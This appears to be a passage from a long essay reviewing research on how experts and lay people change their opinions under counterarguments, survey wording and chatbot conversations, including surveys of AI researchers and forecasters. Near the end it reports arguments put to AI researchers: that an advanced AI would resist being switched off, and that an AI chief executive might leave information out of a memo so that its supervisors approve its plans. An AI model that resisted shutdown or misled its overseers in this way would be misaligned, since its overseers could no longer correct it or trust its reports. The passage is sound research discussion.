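Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann replied with a broader test in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). Some philosophers defend their reliance on intuitions about cases by arguing that experts, unlike lay people, are unlikely to be swayed by irrelevant details. Horvath and Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people on five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists did slightly better than the lay people. They concluded that this was not enough to support the defence in its usual form. Their results still qualify the earlier ones, which concerned the order of two dilemmas and do not show how ethicists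 respond to every kind of framing.

The judges and philosophers may have performed differently because their tasks differed. A judge reading a statute has a text and a trained sense of which facts count under it, and can set aside who the water was for. Someone deciding whether pushing a person is worse than diverting a trolley has no such text. If this explains the difference, experts should have more of an advantage in applying a written rule to a chatbot's reply than in deciding what the rule should be. The explanation is only a guess, because nobody has tested it with rules for AI and the two lines of research also studied different biases.

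### AI researchers and the public

The closest comparison on AI is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025). In May 2024, the team asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about whether AI systems have, or will ever have, subjective experience. The AI researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and the adults were chosen to match the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. By subjective experience, the team meant that a system has its own point of view, from which it perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain.

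Participants made forecasts in one of two assigned formats. In the fixed-date format, they gave the chance that such a system would exist by a given year. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
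| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

To compare the formats, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found the year at which it reached 50 per cent. These years did not differ significantly between the formats (p = .882) or between AI researchers and the public (p = .383). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if no true difference existed, so values this high are no evidence of an effect.

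But the format test pools the two groups, so it could miss an effect that ran one way among researchers and the other way among the public. Testing whether lay people were more sensitive to the format would require estimating the differential effect, which is the difference in the size of the format effect between the two groups.

Judging by the medians, there may be such a difference for the distant future. The median researcher gave a 70 per cent chance by 2100 in the fixed-date format and a 90 per cent chance by 2100 in the other. The gap was wider for the public, whose median answers were a 60 per cent chance by 2100 in the first format and a 90 per cent chance by 2075 in the second. The test of the 50 per cent years does not cover this part of the curve.

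The fixed-probability format had no option for "never", which may explain it. Someone who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience cannot consistently name a year when the chance of one reaches 90 per cent, but respondents had to name one anyway. The median chance of "never" was 25 per cent among the public and 10 per cent among researchers, so the missing option would have affected the public more. The larger gap between the public's answers may therefore come from their beliefs rather than greater suggestibility. So many people also choose round years like 2030 and 2050 that real differences can disappear from the medians.

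Both groups were only moderately confident in their forecasts, with median confidence of 52 per cent for the public and 51 per cent for the researchers. Since the researchers were no surer than the public, there is little reason on the Bayesian account to expect their views to shift less on this question.

Dreksler and colleagues also ran an experiment that came closer to a challenge, because it gave people a reason to change their answer. Participants imagined that they worked at a technology company ten years in the future and had come to believe that its most advanced AI model had subjective experience. They rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). One group learned nothing more, a second learned that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, and a third learned that it had such safeguards.

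| Average support | Nothing more | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.54 |
| Public | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.25 |

Being told that there were no safeguards lowered support by 1.12 points among researchers and by 0.74 among the public. The drop was 0.38 points larger among researchers, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.03 to 0.73. This evidence is weak, because the gap is the largest among several possible comparisons, and a single test across all three conditions gives a p-value of about 0.10. The published analysis tested whether the groups differed on average and whether the information mattered, but not whether the information affected the groups differently.

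The pattern makes sense if many members of the public already assumed that a technology company would not have safeguards. They would then learn little from hearing that there were none, while hearing that there were some would raise their support, as it did by 0.21 points. The researchers seem to have assumed that a company would have safeguards, since hearing about them barely changed their support. If this is right, the group that found the news more surprising changed its views more, and different news could have produced the opposite result.

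Only 6.2 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation took part, although each got the equivalent of 50 dollars and the email did not reveal the exact topic. At that rate, it would take nearly 13,000 invitations to recruit the 800 experts needed, by the calculation above, to detect a gap of 0.7 points. Those who answer may also be unusually interested in such surveys or unusually willing to reconsider their views.

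### Dates and odds

Other surveys show that AI researchers can be very sensitive to wording, even on questions about their own field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports on a survey that asked researchers when machines would reach various milestones. Like Dreksler and colleagues, the organisers used both a fixed-date and a fixed-probability format. Perfectly consistent answers would fit on one curve in either format, but the researchers' answers depended on the format in every prediction question. The organisers could not say which format was better, so they averaged the two.

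Katja Grace, who led the survey, described the size of the effect in a 2017 post for the research group AI Impacts. Researchers who were asked for the year when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task typically put it 40 years away. Those who were asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years typically answered 30 per cent, not 50. Grace added that an earlier trial with lay people, recruited on an online marketplace for small jobs, had shown the same tendency on most of the questions. This is a rare case of the same wording effect appearing in both AI researchers and lay people, although the trial was done to prepare for the survey, not to compare the two groups.

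A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), again gave half of its respondents each format. It also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the researchers placed a 50% chance for occupations about 70 years after a 50% chance for tasks.

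The dates forecast in both surveys are now out of date, but the gap between them is still instructive. A government that had asked only about tasks would have planned for a change a lifetime sooner than one that had asked only about occupations, and both could have claimed to be following the experts. Part of the gap may have a reasonable explanation. In the earlier survey, researchers were asked about all occupations after estimating when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have reminded them of work that is hard to automate. Respondents may also have understood "task" as something small and well defined. But if so, the wording determined what they thought about, which is how Zaller's theory explains unstable answers among the public.

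Wording can have an even larger effect when probabilities are very small. Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results it introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed participants from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), through being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), to a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for AI was now 1 in 30 million.

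The estimate fell from 2 per cent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The estimate for human extinction from any cause fell by a similar factor, from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million. Counterarguments are very unlikely to move opinion as far as this change in the question did.

The drop may reflect what people learned from the examples rather than a distortion. Most people have little feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and a known example gives them something to compare with. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, demonstrated this in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she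 changed her estimate to about 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct answer of roughly 1 in 50,000.

A later check makes learning a less convincing explanation for the survey results. Karger's team removed the lowest examples from the list, and several participants then chose the lowest number left, so their answers depended on where the list ended. Karger pointed out that they may only have meant that the risk was very low, whatever the number. The same problem can affect percentages. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, had described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent. Someone who considers 15 per cent small and someone who considers 1 in 30 million small may hold much the same view.

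The survey also changed the response format and the list of examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. An experiment could measure this by varying them separately.

As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the odds format on experts. Another employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts because most had already formed views on these risks. That guess is reasonable and agrees with Converse's finding that people give steadier answers on subjects they care about. A reader replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter a great deal. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of only a thousand, a 3 per cent risk would become about 1 in 33,000.

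## Counterarguments put to members of the public

Pollsters have presented counterarguments to the people they interview since at least 1939, when a Roper survey for *Fortune* magazine did so. The interviewer asks for an opinion, raises an objection, and asks whether the person still thinks the same. Researchers have since used this format in experiments, and some now use a chatbot to present the counterarguments. Most of this work has challenged only members of the public, so it shows how readily lay people change an answer but is indirect evidence on whether experts would change theirs less.

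### Interviewers who argue back

In March 2017, interviewers conducting a survey for the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health policy organisation, asked people whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. They asked supporters what they would think if they heard that the requirement would make some people pay for benefits they did not use, and 28 per cent dropped their support. They asked opponents what they would think if they heard that, without the requirement, plans with maternity cover would become unaffordable for some people who needed it, and 43 per cent dropped their opposition.

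Marshall (2018), in *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments*, collected 287 counterarguments from American polls conducted between 1973 and 2018. On average, 38 per cent of people dropped their first answer by switching to the opposite one, saying "don't know" or refusing to answer. The rate varied from 2 to 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

People switched less on familiar subjects such as wars and pensions. Supporters of a proposal switched about 5 points more often than opponents, and each counterargument a person had already heard on the issue added about 4 points. People who answered online switched about 9 points more often than others. Marshall's model predicts a switching rate of 60 per cent for someone who supports an unfamiliar proposal, answers late in an online survey and has already heard three counterarguments. It predicts 21 per cent for someone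 who opposes a proposal about a war, answers early in a survey by telephone or in person and has heard none. An online consultation on chatbots is closer to the first case. But the model explains only about a fifth of the variation, so much of it must depend on other things, probably including how good each argument was.

The higher rate online is some evidence against the idea that people give way to please the interviewer, since an online survey has no interviewer. Marshall had expected the higher rate, assuming that people find it embarrassing to change their minds in front of someone. But people may also answer online surveys less carefully, and so have less of a view to defend. The effect of repeated counterarguments is also ambiguous, because a fourth objection can supply a new reason or just wear people down.

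Political scientists had used the format to test how firmly people held views that looked settled. In *The New Politics of Race*, Sniderman describes the interviews behind *The Scar of Race* (1993), which he wrote with Thomas Piazza. The interviewers tried to talk white Americans out of whatever position they took on four policies. They succeeded with 44 per cent of people on government spending to help black Americans, 42 per cent on fair treatment in employment, 24 per cent on fair housing laws and 20 per cent on affirmative action in colleges. Sniderman stresses that people were open to argument in both directions, on a subject where everyone had assumed that they knew their own minds.

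James Gibson used the method in Russia in 1996 and published the results as *A Sober Second Thought* (1998). Interviewers asked people to imagine that the authorities had kept a group the respondent disliked off the ballot for parliament, then asked whether they supported that decision. Gibson treated the answer as an "opening bid" and had the interviewers argue against it. Tolerant people were more easily persuaded to change their answer than intolerant ones. Dogmatic people also changed more, which Gibson attributes to their having thought little about the first question. A blunt, confident first answer is therefore poor evidence that someone will stick to it.

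The available figures are approximate at best, because they come from Wikisum's *Gibson*, a set of anonymous student notes whose archivist warns readers not to rely on them. According to the notes, each person heard three counterarguments and could change sides after each one. The intolerant share fell from about 67 per cent of the sample to about 50, and the tolerant share from about 23 per cent to about 13. About a quarter of the intolerant abandoned their position, compared with more than two fifths of the tolerant.

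If these figures are roughly right, who is challenged can decide the result. Challenging only intolerant people would leave the country about evenly divided, while challenging only tolerant people would leave about 77 per cent intolerant. Someone organising a consultation on AI could produce a similar swing without misleading anyone, by preparing good objections to human-like chatbots and none to mechanical ones.

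### When everyone hears the other side

Challenging both sides equally does not necessarily improve people's answers, even if it seems fairer. Jackman and Sniderman (2006), in *The Limits of Deliberative Discussion*, tested this in a large survey in France by reducing political discussion to a single exchange, in which a person takes one of two sides and hears an argument for the other. They assumed that both sides' arguments were equally good, and that politically sophisticated people were more likely to start on the side that suited their considered view. They used people's general ideology as a rough measure of that view. The exchange led at least as many people away from the position that suited their ideology as towards it, and they concluded that in this sense the deliberation was "for naught".

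This can happen even when both sides change their answers at the same rate. Suppose 60 people in 100 start with the answer that suits their outlook and 40 do not. If an interviewer argues with all of them and 30 per cent of each group change their answer, 18 people leave the suitable answer and 12 adopt it, so the total falls from 60 to 54. The total rises only if the 40 change their answers more than one and a half times as often as the 60. If 80 people had started with the suitable answer, the other 20 would have to change theirs more than four times as often as the 80.

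If experts start with a well-considered answer more often than lay people do, contradicting every expert is more likely to make their answers worse. Experts would have to reject bad objections much more often than good ones to keep their answers from getting worse overall. An expert who changed their answer as readily as a lay person would be showing poor judgement, at least when the arguments on both sides are equally strong.

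The French result is a limited warning about consultations. A citizens' assembly has days for discussion, and participants can answer an objection and hear a response. Ideology is also a doubtful guide to what someone would think after full reflection. It is even less useful for AI, because it is unclear what a left-wing or right-wing position on human-like chatbots would be.

Marshall's review of earlier studies suggests that people switch sides most when they hold their first view weakly, know little about the issue or feel conflicted about it. Zaller's model predicts this when an interviewer makes sure everyone receives the argument. Marshall could not check this pattern across the 287 counterarguments because the original data were often missing or used different codes for education and other personal characteristics.

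### What happens without an argument

A switching rate overstates an argument's effect, because some people would have changed their answer anyway. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 American participants rated one of three policies, including police use of live facial recognition. The control group then watched an unrelated seven-minute video and rated the policy again. On the seven-point scale, 17.4 per cent of them chose a different number, and 6.4 per cent moved between for, neutral and against. If people in Marshall's polls would have changed their answers about as often without a challenge, most of the 38 per cent who switched did so because of the challenge.

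Members of the public who changed their views after hearing a counterargument may have been responding to the reason it gave or merely to being questioned. Testing an objection with no content, such as "are you sure, given how complicated this is?", would help to separate the two. If it changed as many views as a reasoned objection, the content of the argument could not explain the change. Studies that ask people to reflect, without telling them that they are wrong, are another way to investigate this.

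In *Does Reason Giving Affect Political Attitudes*, some people in Britain had to give reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues. This had very little effect on how stable, polarised or ideologically consistent their opinions were. The AI-guided reflection study went further by asking people to examine their own reasons. One group spent seven minutes writing about their view, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Another group discussed the same things with a chatbot told to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their view.

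| Activity before the group discussion | Changed their rating | Moved between for, neutral and against |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Conversation with the neutral chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% |

The chatbot's questions led about 7 per cent of people to change category, after subtracting the rate of change among the controls. Probing questions can therefore change opinions without a counterargument, though the effect is small compared with the switching rates in the polls. People who wrote alone ended with slightly more extreme positions than the controls, perhaps because they rehearsed their own case without interruption.

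Everyone then joined a text discussion in a group of three. By the end, ratings had moved an average of 0.73 points from where they started among people who had talked to the chatbot, 0.76 among those who had written alone and 0.79 among those who had watched the video. These averages are too close to tell apart, so the chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway.

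Groups had better discussions after the chatbot conversations, according to an AI judge that scored messages on how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated opposing arguments. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. The judge was the same language model that had asked the questions, so it may have favoured the style of reasoning it had encouraged, although checks against human ratings and a second model supported the scores. If the scores are sound, discussions of different quality can change views by the same amount, so measuring only the change in views would miss the difference in quality.

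### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues tested ordinary chatbots on a larger scale for DeliberationBench, their benchmark based on deliberative polls. They recruited 4,088 American adults online and assigned each to one of twelve policy topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls. Half the topics came from Meta's forum and were about chatbots, while the others were about taxes, benefits, climate and voting. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

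The opening message, which people could edit, asked the chatbot to be a "discussion partner" and help them explore their own views. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade or disagree, so the experiment tests a gentler influence than an interviewer's counterargument. The changes were modest compared with those in earlier research in which models were told to persuade.

People's answers moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the chatbot proposals and 0.94 for the others, counting movement in either direction. Policy conversations changed views more than travel conversations did, but these two averages include movement that would have happened anyway. For example, if one person drifts from 5 to 6 and another from 6 to 5 for no reason, each adds a point to the total.

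Lay people may have moved further on the AI questions because they had thought about them less, as Converse and Zaller would predict. But the same lack of settled opinion would also make their answers less steady even without a conversation. The participants' own reports suggest that this unsteadiness explains some of the extra movement. When Hewitt and colleagues asked participants whether the conversation had changed their views, 43.8 per cent said yes for the AI topics and 44.0 per cent for the others, although their answers moved more on AI.

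The choice of model made no clear difference to how views changed, even though people rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others. Hewitt and colleagues compared people by party and initial attitudes, but did not report whether those who knew more about a topic changed their views less. Participants said how much they had used AI, but experience of using a chatbot is a poor proxy for professional knowledge of how one works.

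### Whether polls are a good yardstick

Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as they had in the polls. This pattern held for the AI proposals (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02), but did not appear among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots' influence was broadly beneficial, which depends on the assumption that the polls changed opinions for the better.

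One weakness of DeliberationBench is that it measures change in the polls from participants' answers before and after deliberation, without subtracting the change in a control group. In Meta's forum, American participants' support for human-like chatbots, provided the user is informed, rose less than the control group's. DeliberationBench would count a chatbot that raised support for this proposal as agreeing with deliberation, even though the forum's own effect, if any, was to lower support. Subtracting the control group's change, where a poll had a control group, would make the benchmark more reliable.

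Average opinion can also move in the same direction for different reasons. The polls brought people's opinions closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. The gap did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, but the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a neighbour with opposing politics is less likely to do.

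The agreement may also come from shared material. A language model trained on public debate about ranked-choice voting has probably learned the arguments that experts put in a briefing on it. If both present the same case, people's views will shift in the same direction whether or not the case is sound. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that briefing writers cannot take a neutral standpoint. They also point out that a chatbot might inform people better than a poll did, yet score badly because it shifted their views in the opposite direction from the poll.

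The benchmark is still useful for detecting possible problems. If a company's chatbot moved people towards rules that benefited the company, and a poll on the same rules had moved them the other way, someone ought to investigate.

### A chatbot that disagrees

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT argue against the moral judgments of 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged two trolley cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman had given to philosophers, one about diverting the trolley with a switch and the other about pushing someone from a footbridge. An experimenter reminded them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT arguing against it from five perspectives. The participants read the argument aloud and judged the case again.

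About 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement on the switch dilemma and 37 per cent on the footbridge dilemma. These rates are close to Marshall's average, although the subject, country and source of the argument were different. The study had no group that judged the dilemmas twice without an argument, so some participants may have changed their answers anyway. It also had no human make the same argument, so it cannot show that using an AI made a difference.

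Older people reversed their judgements somewhat more often than students, by 39 to 23 per cent on the switch and 41 to 32 per cent on the footbridge, though the overall difference could be chance (p = 0.08). The older people had also been more confident in their first answers, yet once the researchers took age and other characteristics into account, less confident people were more likely to reverse on the switch. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse on both. Trust in AI and previous use of chatbots made no clear difference.

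Among the older participants, those who reversed their answer on the footbridge dilemma scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on the chatbot for some of their thinking. This explanation is uncertain because only 9 of the 74 had ever used such a chatbot, compared with 47 of the 56 students, and some may have been impressed by the novelty. Neither age nor cognitive scores measure expertise, and the students were no more expert in ethics than the older participants.

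After the second judgement, the researchers told participants that the AI had an argument ready for either answer, and that its disagreement did not mean their answer was wrong. Asking for a third judgement at that point would have been a good test for distortion. Participants who had found a good reason in the argument could keep their new answer, while those who had changed it because they thought the chatbot had judged them wrong would no longer have a reason to. Researchers could also play the same recordings to moral philosophers.

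### One adviser or two

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so when someone changes their mind about one, the change cannot be marked right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, a participant questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for or against the claim and was right about half the time. In others, two AI advisers argued opposite sides in front of the participant for three rounds.

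People's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one. Because the two sets of sessions began at slightly different levels, the fairest measure of the advantage of two advisers is the difference between these changes, about 8 points. The table shows the results with one adviser.

| What the single adviser argued | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
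|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, against the person's wrong answer | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| A falsehood, against the person's right answer | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |
| The truth, in support of the person's right answer | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| A falsehood, in support of the person's wrong answer | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |

People changed their answer in about 60 per cent of sessions where the adviser disagreed with them, compared with about 14 per cent where it agreed. They gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, but a wrong adviser still talked them out of half of their right answers. A consultation in which the public hears from one articulate expert has the same weakness, because its result depends heavily on whether that expert is right.

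Hearing both sides most clearly helped people with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6 per cent of sessions with two. Sceptics became more accurate in both formats, and the difference between the formats could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

Rahman and colleagues also compared sessions by people's initial confidence, the closest their study comes to comparing people by expertise. With one adviser, people with low confidence gave up 40.7 per cent of their right answers, and those with high confidence 26.7 per cent. With two advisers, the figures were 11.8 and 13.1 per cent. Less confident people were more vulnerable to one-sided advice, but hearing the opposing case seems to have removed the difference. If lay people differ from experts mainly in being less sure, any difference in how much their views change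 could depend on whether organisers present one side or both.

This result concerns questions of fact. When two advisers argue over whether cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones, one of them can point to supporting evidence. Researchers can't use accuracy to compare the formats if the argument is over whether an adult should be free to fall in love with a chatbot, though hearing both sides still protects people from an organiser who would have presented only one.

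### Expert perspectives on request

Organisers can also influence lay people by choosing which expert concerns to show them, without arguing for any conclusion. AI-Voyager, a system for reading and questioning AI laws with the help of a chatbot, can discuss a bill in general terms or through five preset perspectives, or "lenses": AI developer, policymaker, philosopher, civilian and "alignment agent". The designers decided what each lens covers. The AI developer lens covers implementation problems and ways a system could fail, and the philosopher lens covers rights, duties, consequences and fairness.

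In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observed 24 people aged 18 to 24 exploring two bills, a New York law on automated hiring tools and a North Carolina proposal on chatbots that handle health information. Each person explored one bill with the lenses and the other without them. Most preferred using the lenses, which raised issues that would have taken them longer to find alone. One participant chose the AI developer lens because its concerns would be unfamiliar.

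One participant warned that preset perspectives could sort the issues into "buckets" and "restrict thinking", and another found that working without them "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more". Two comments are too few to show how common this problem is, but a survey of opinions before and after would miss it. A person can keep the same view of a bill while overlooking an objection because none of the five perspectives led to it.

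The system's suggested questions had a similar influence. One participant clicked on a suggestion about the North Carolina bill's rule that companies keep certain data for at least 60 days, noticed that the bill did not require deletion afterwards, and later proposed clarifying the point. The proposal is sensible, and the participant may well have endorsed it on reflection, but a legislator who received it as public comment could not tell that the software had raised the subject. Participants also tended to trust answers because they came with citations, which participants rarely opened.

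Gaikwad and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinion of the bills changed. A language model wrote the text of the lenses, so the study is evidence about how people use a framing labelled as expert, but it cannot show how they would respond to real developers and philosophers. An experiment could give the lenses to a random half of a larger group and ask everyone to list their concerns about a bill. If people with the lenses raised more issues in total but fewer outside the five perspectives, both the majority who liked the lenses and the two who had doubts would be right.

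### From lay people to experts

Comparing a switching rate from one of these studies with a rate from interviews with AI researchers could mislead, because rates vary widely between counterarguments. If switching rates have a standard deviation of 17 points, as in Marshall's figures, the difference between the rates for two counterarguments picked at random has a standard deviation of about 24 points (17 × √2), even when both are put to the same public. Suppose 38 per cent of lay people gave way to one objection and 20 per cent of experts gave way to another. That 18-point gap would be smaller than many gaps between two objections put to lay people alone.

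Comparing lay people with each other avoids this problem, because they can all hear the same argument. Those who know less or feel less sure generally change their answers more. A reasonable guess is that experts, who know more and usually feel surer, would change theirs less, but this extends the trend well beyond the people measured. A member of the public who reads about AI every week may still know far less than someone who trains models for a living, and has no career or published position to defend. The trend also weakened or disappeared when Rahman and colleagues presented both sides, so a gap predicted from one-sided interviews might not appear in a balanced forum.

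Studies of lay people alone give better evidence on whether lay views change for good reasons than on whether they change more than expert views. People abandoned half of their right answers when an adviser was wrong, which is a problem whatever experts would have done. If experts did so just as often, the problem would be worse, because organisers couldn't solve it by asking experts instead.

Some of these experiments would be fairly easy to extend. Hewitt and colleagues have published their code and data, so another team could give AI researchers the same chatbot proposals, with the same choice between a conversation about policy and one about travel. The team would also need new lay participants, because both the models and public opinion about chatbots have changed since the original study.

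## Counterarguments put to AI researchers and forecasters

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and put two arguments about the dangers of advanced AI to nearly all of them. Most of the researchers had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 38 were doctoral students. The alignment argument is that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, because nobody knows how to turn human values into a formula that a machine can optimise. The incentives argument is that such a system will try to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach its goal once off. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive that leaves information out of a memo so that its human supervisors will approve its plans.

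Many researchers objected, some saying that developers would test a system before releasing it, and others that people's goals also conflict and AI would not necessarily be worse. Gates discussed these objections with them, so the interviews were like the polls in which interviewers argue back, but much longer and freer.

### What the interviewees said had changed

At least 18 researchers called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another. They may have changed their minds or accepted only part of the argument. Their answers about timing are clearer evidence of changed minds. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI able to do all human jobs would never arrive, yet nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation.

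Gates also asked interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 (41 per cent) said yes. The share among all 97 interviewees was probably lower, because Gates asked the question mainly in later interviews and tended to skip it with people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25 per cent.

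Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of the interviews, reports that 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Only four people didn't reply, so the result can't be due to only enthusiasts replying.

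But people could report a "lasting effect" without having moved towards the interviewer's arguments. Among people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the rest. Seven of the 19 people who had said in the interview that they had not changed their minds also reported one. Some of them may have found the conversation interesting, or thought of a better objection.

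All these answers are self-reports requested by the interviewer, so some people may have said yes out of politeness. Gates also had no control group and no lay group. The figures therefore show that many AI researchers are willing to say an argument affected them, but they don't measure whether the researchers' views changed, or whether experts and lay people differ in how much their views change.

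The interviewees were also experts in a limited sense, since only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the subject of one of the two arguments. The analysis tentatively suggests that people new to AI safety were more likely to report a lasting effect, and none of the three who already worked on alignment reported one. Bayes' rule would predict this if the newcomers were less sure of their views. A machine learning researcher may therefore respond to an unfamiliar argument much as an informed lay person would.

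### A test with a control group

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale, then read a short text and rated the statements again. Field randomly assigned them one of three warnings about advanced technology or, as a control, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophic risk.

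People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. Field interprets this as resistance to changing perspective and a sign that experts hold "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". The study is too small to support that interpretation. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly spread. If individual changes in ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the three warnings together would have had to move people about 0.55 points further than the baseline article did for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. In Coppock and colleagues' experiment, an opinion piece on veterans moved policy professionals by 0.15 standard deviations, which would be less than 0.2 points on Field's scale. Field would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size.

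Field also found that 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the idea behind the incentives argument, or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Field therefore suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be so, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a good introduction should change people's views at least a little, but the survey was too small to show whether it did.

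### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave experts and superforecasters far longer to persuade each other. It included 80 experts, 32 of them AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics, over periods of up to about two years. Superforecasters are hard to classify as lay people or experts because most know less about AI than specialists do, but they have much more practice than the average lay person in estimating probabilities and revising them.

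From June to October, the participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and worked in teams to improve their forecasts and written reasons. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar describes the AI results and sets out the arguments the teams recorded. Some forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others replied that there were many ways to cause a catastrophe and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

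The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about human extinction, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Participants scored better the more accurately they predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. The organisers also offered prizes for good explanations. These rules gave participants a reason to understand the other side and write persuasively, but someone could earn a perfect reciprocal score while disagreeing with everyone.

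The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. If each group had considered the other equally reliable and moved to the geometric mean of the two forecasts, both would have ended at about 1.1 per cent.

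Participants may have had good reason not to change their forecasts. A superforecaster who joined the tournament probably already knew that many AI specialists were worried, and may have allowed for this in the first forecast. Hearing it again from a colleague would then be no reason to revise it. This can't explain why months of detailed arguments made so little difference, unless both sides had already heard most of those too.

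### Why so few forecasts moved

Several participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, tried to explain why so few minds had changed. One blamed fading effort and incentives, since the experts and superforecasters started talking to each other only after months of work, when nobody had to post in the forum any more. Among experts, 51 per cent dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. But the institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, so fading effort can't be the whole explanation.

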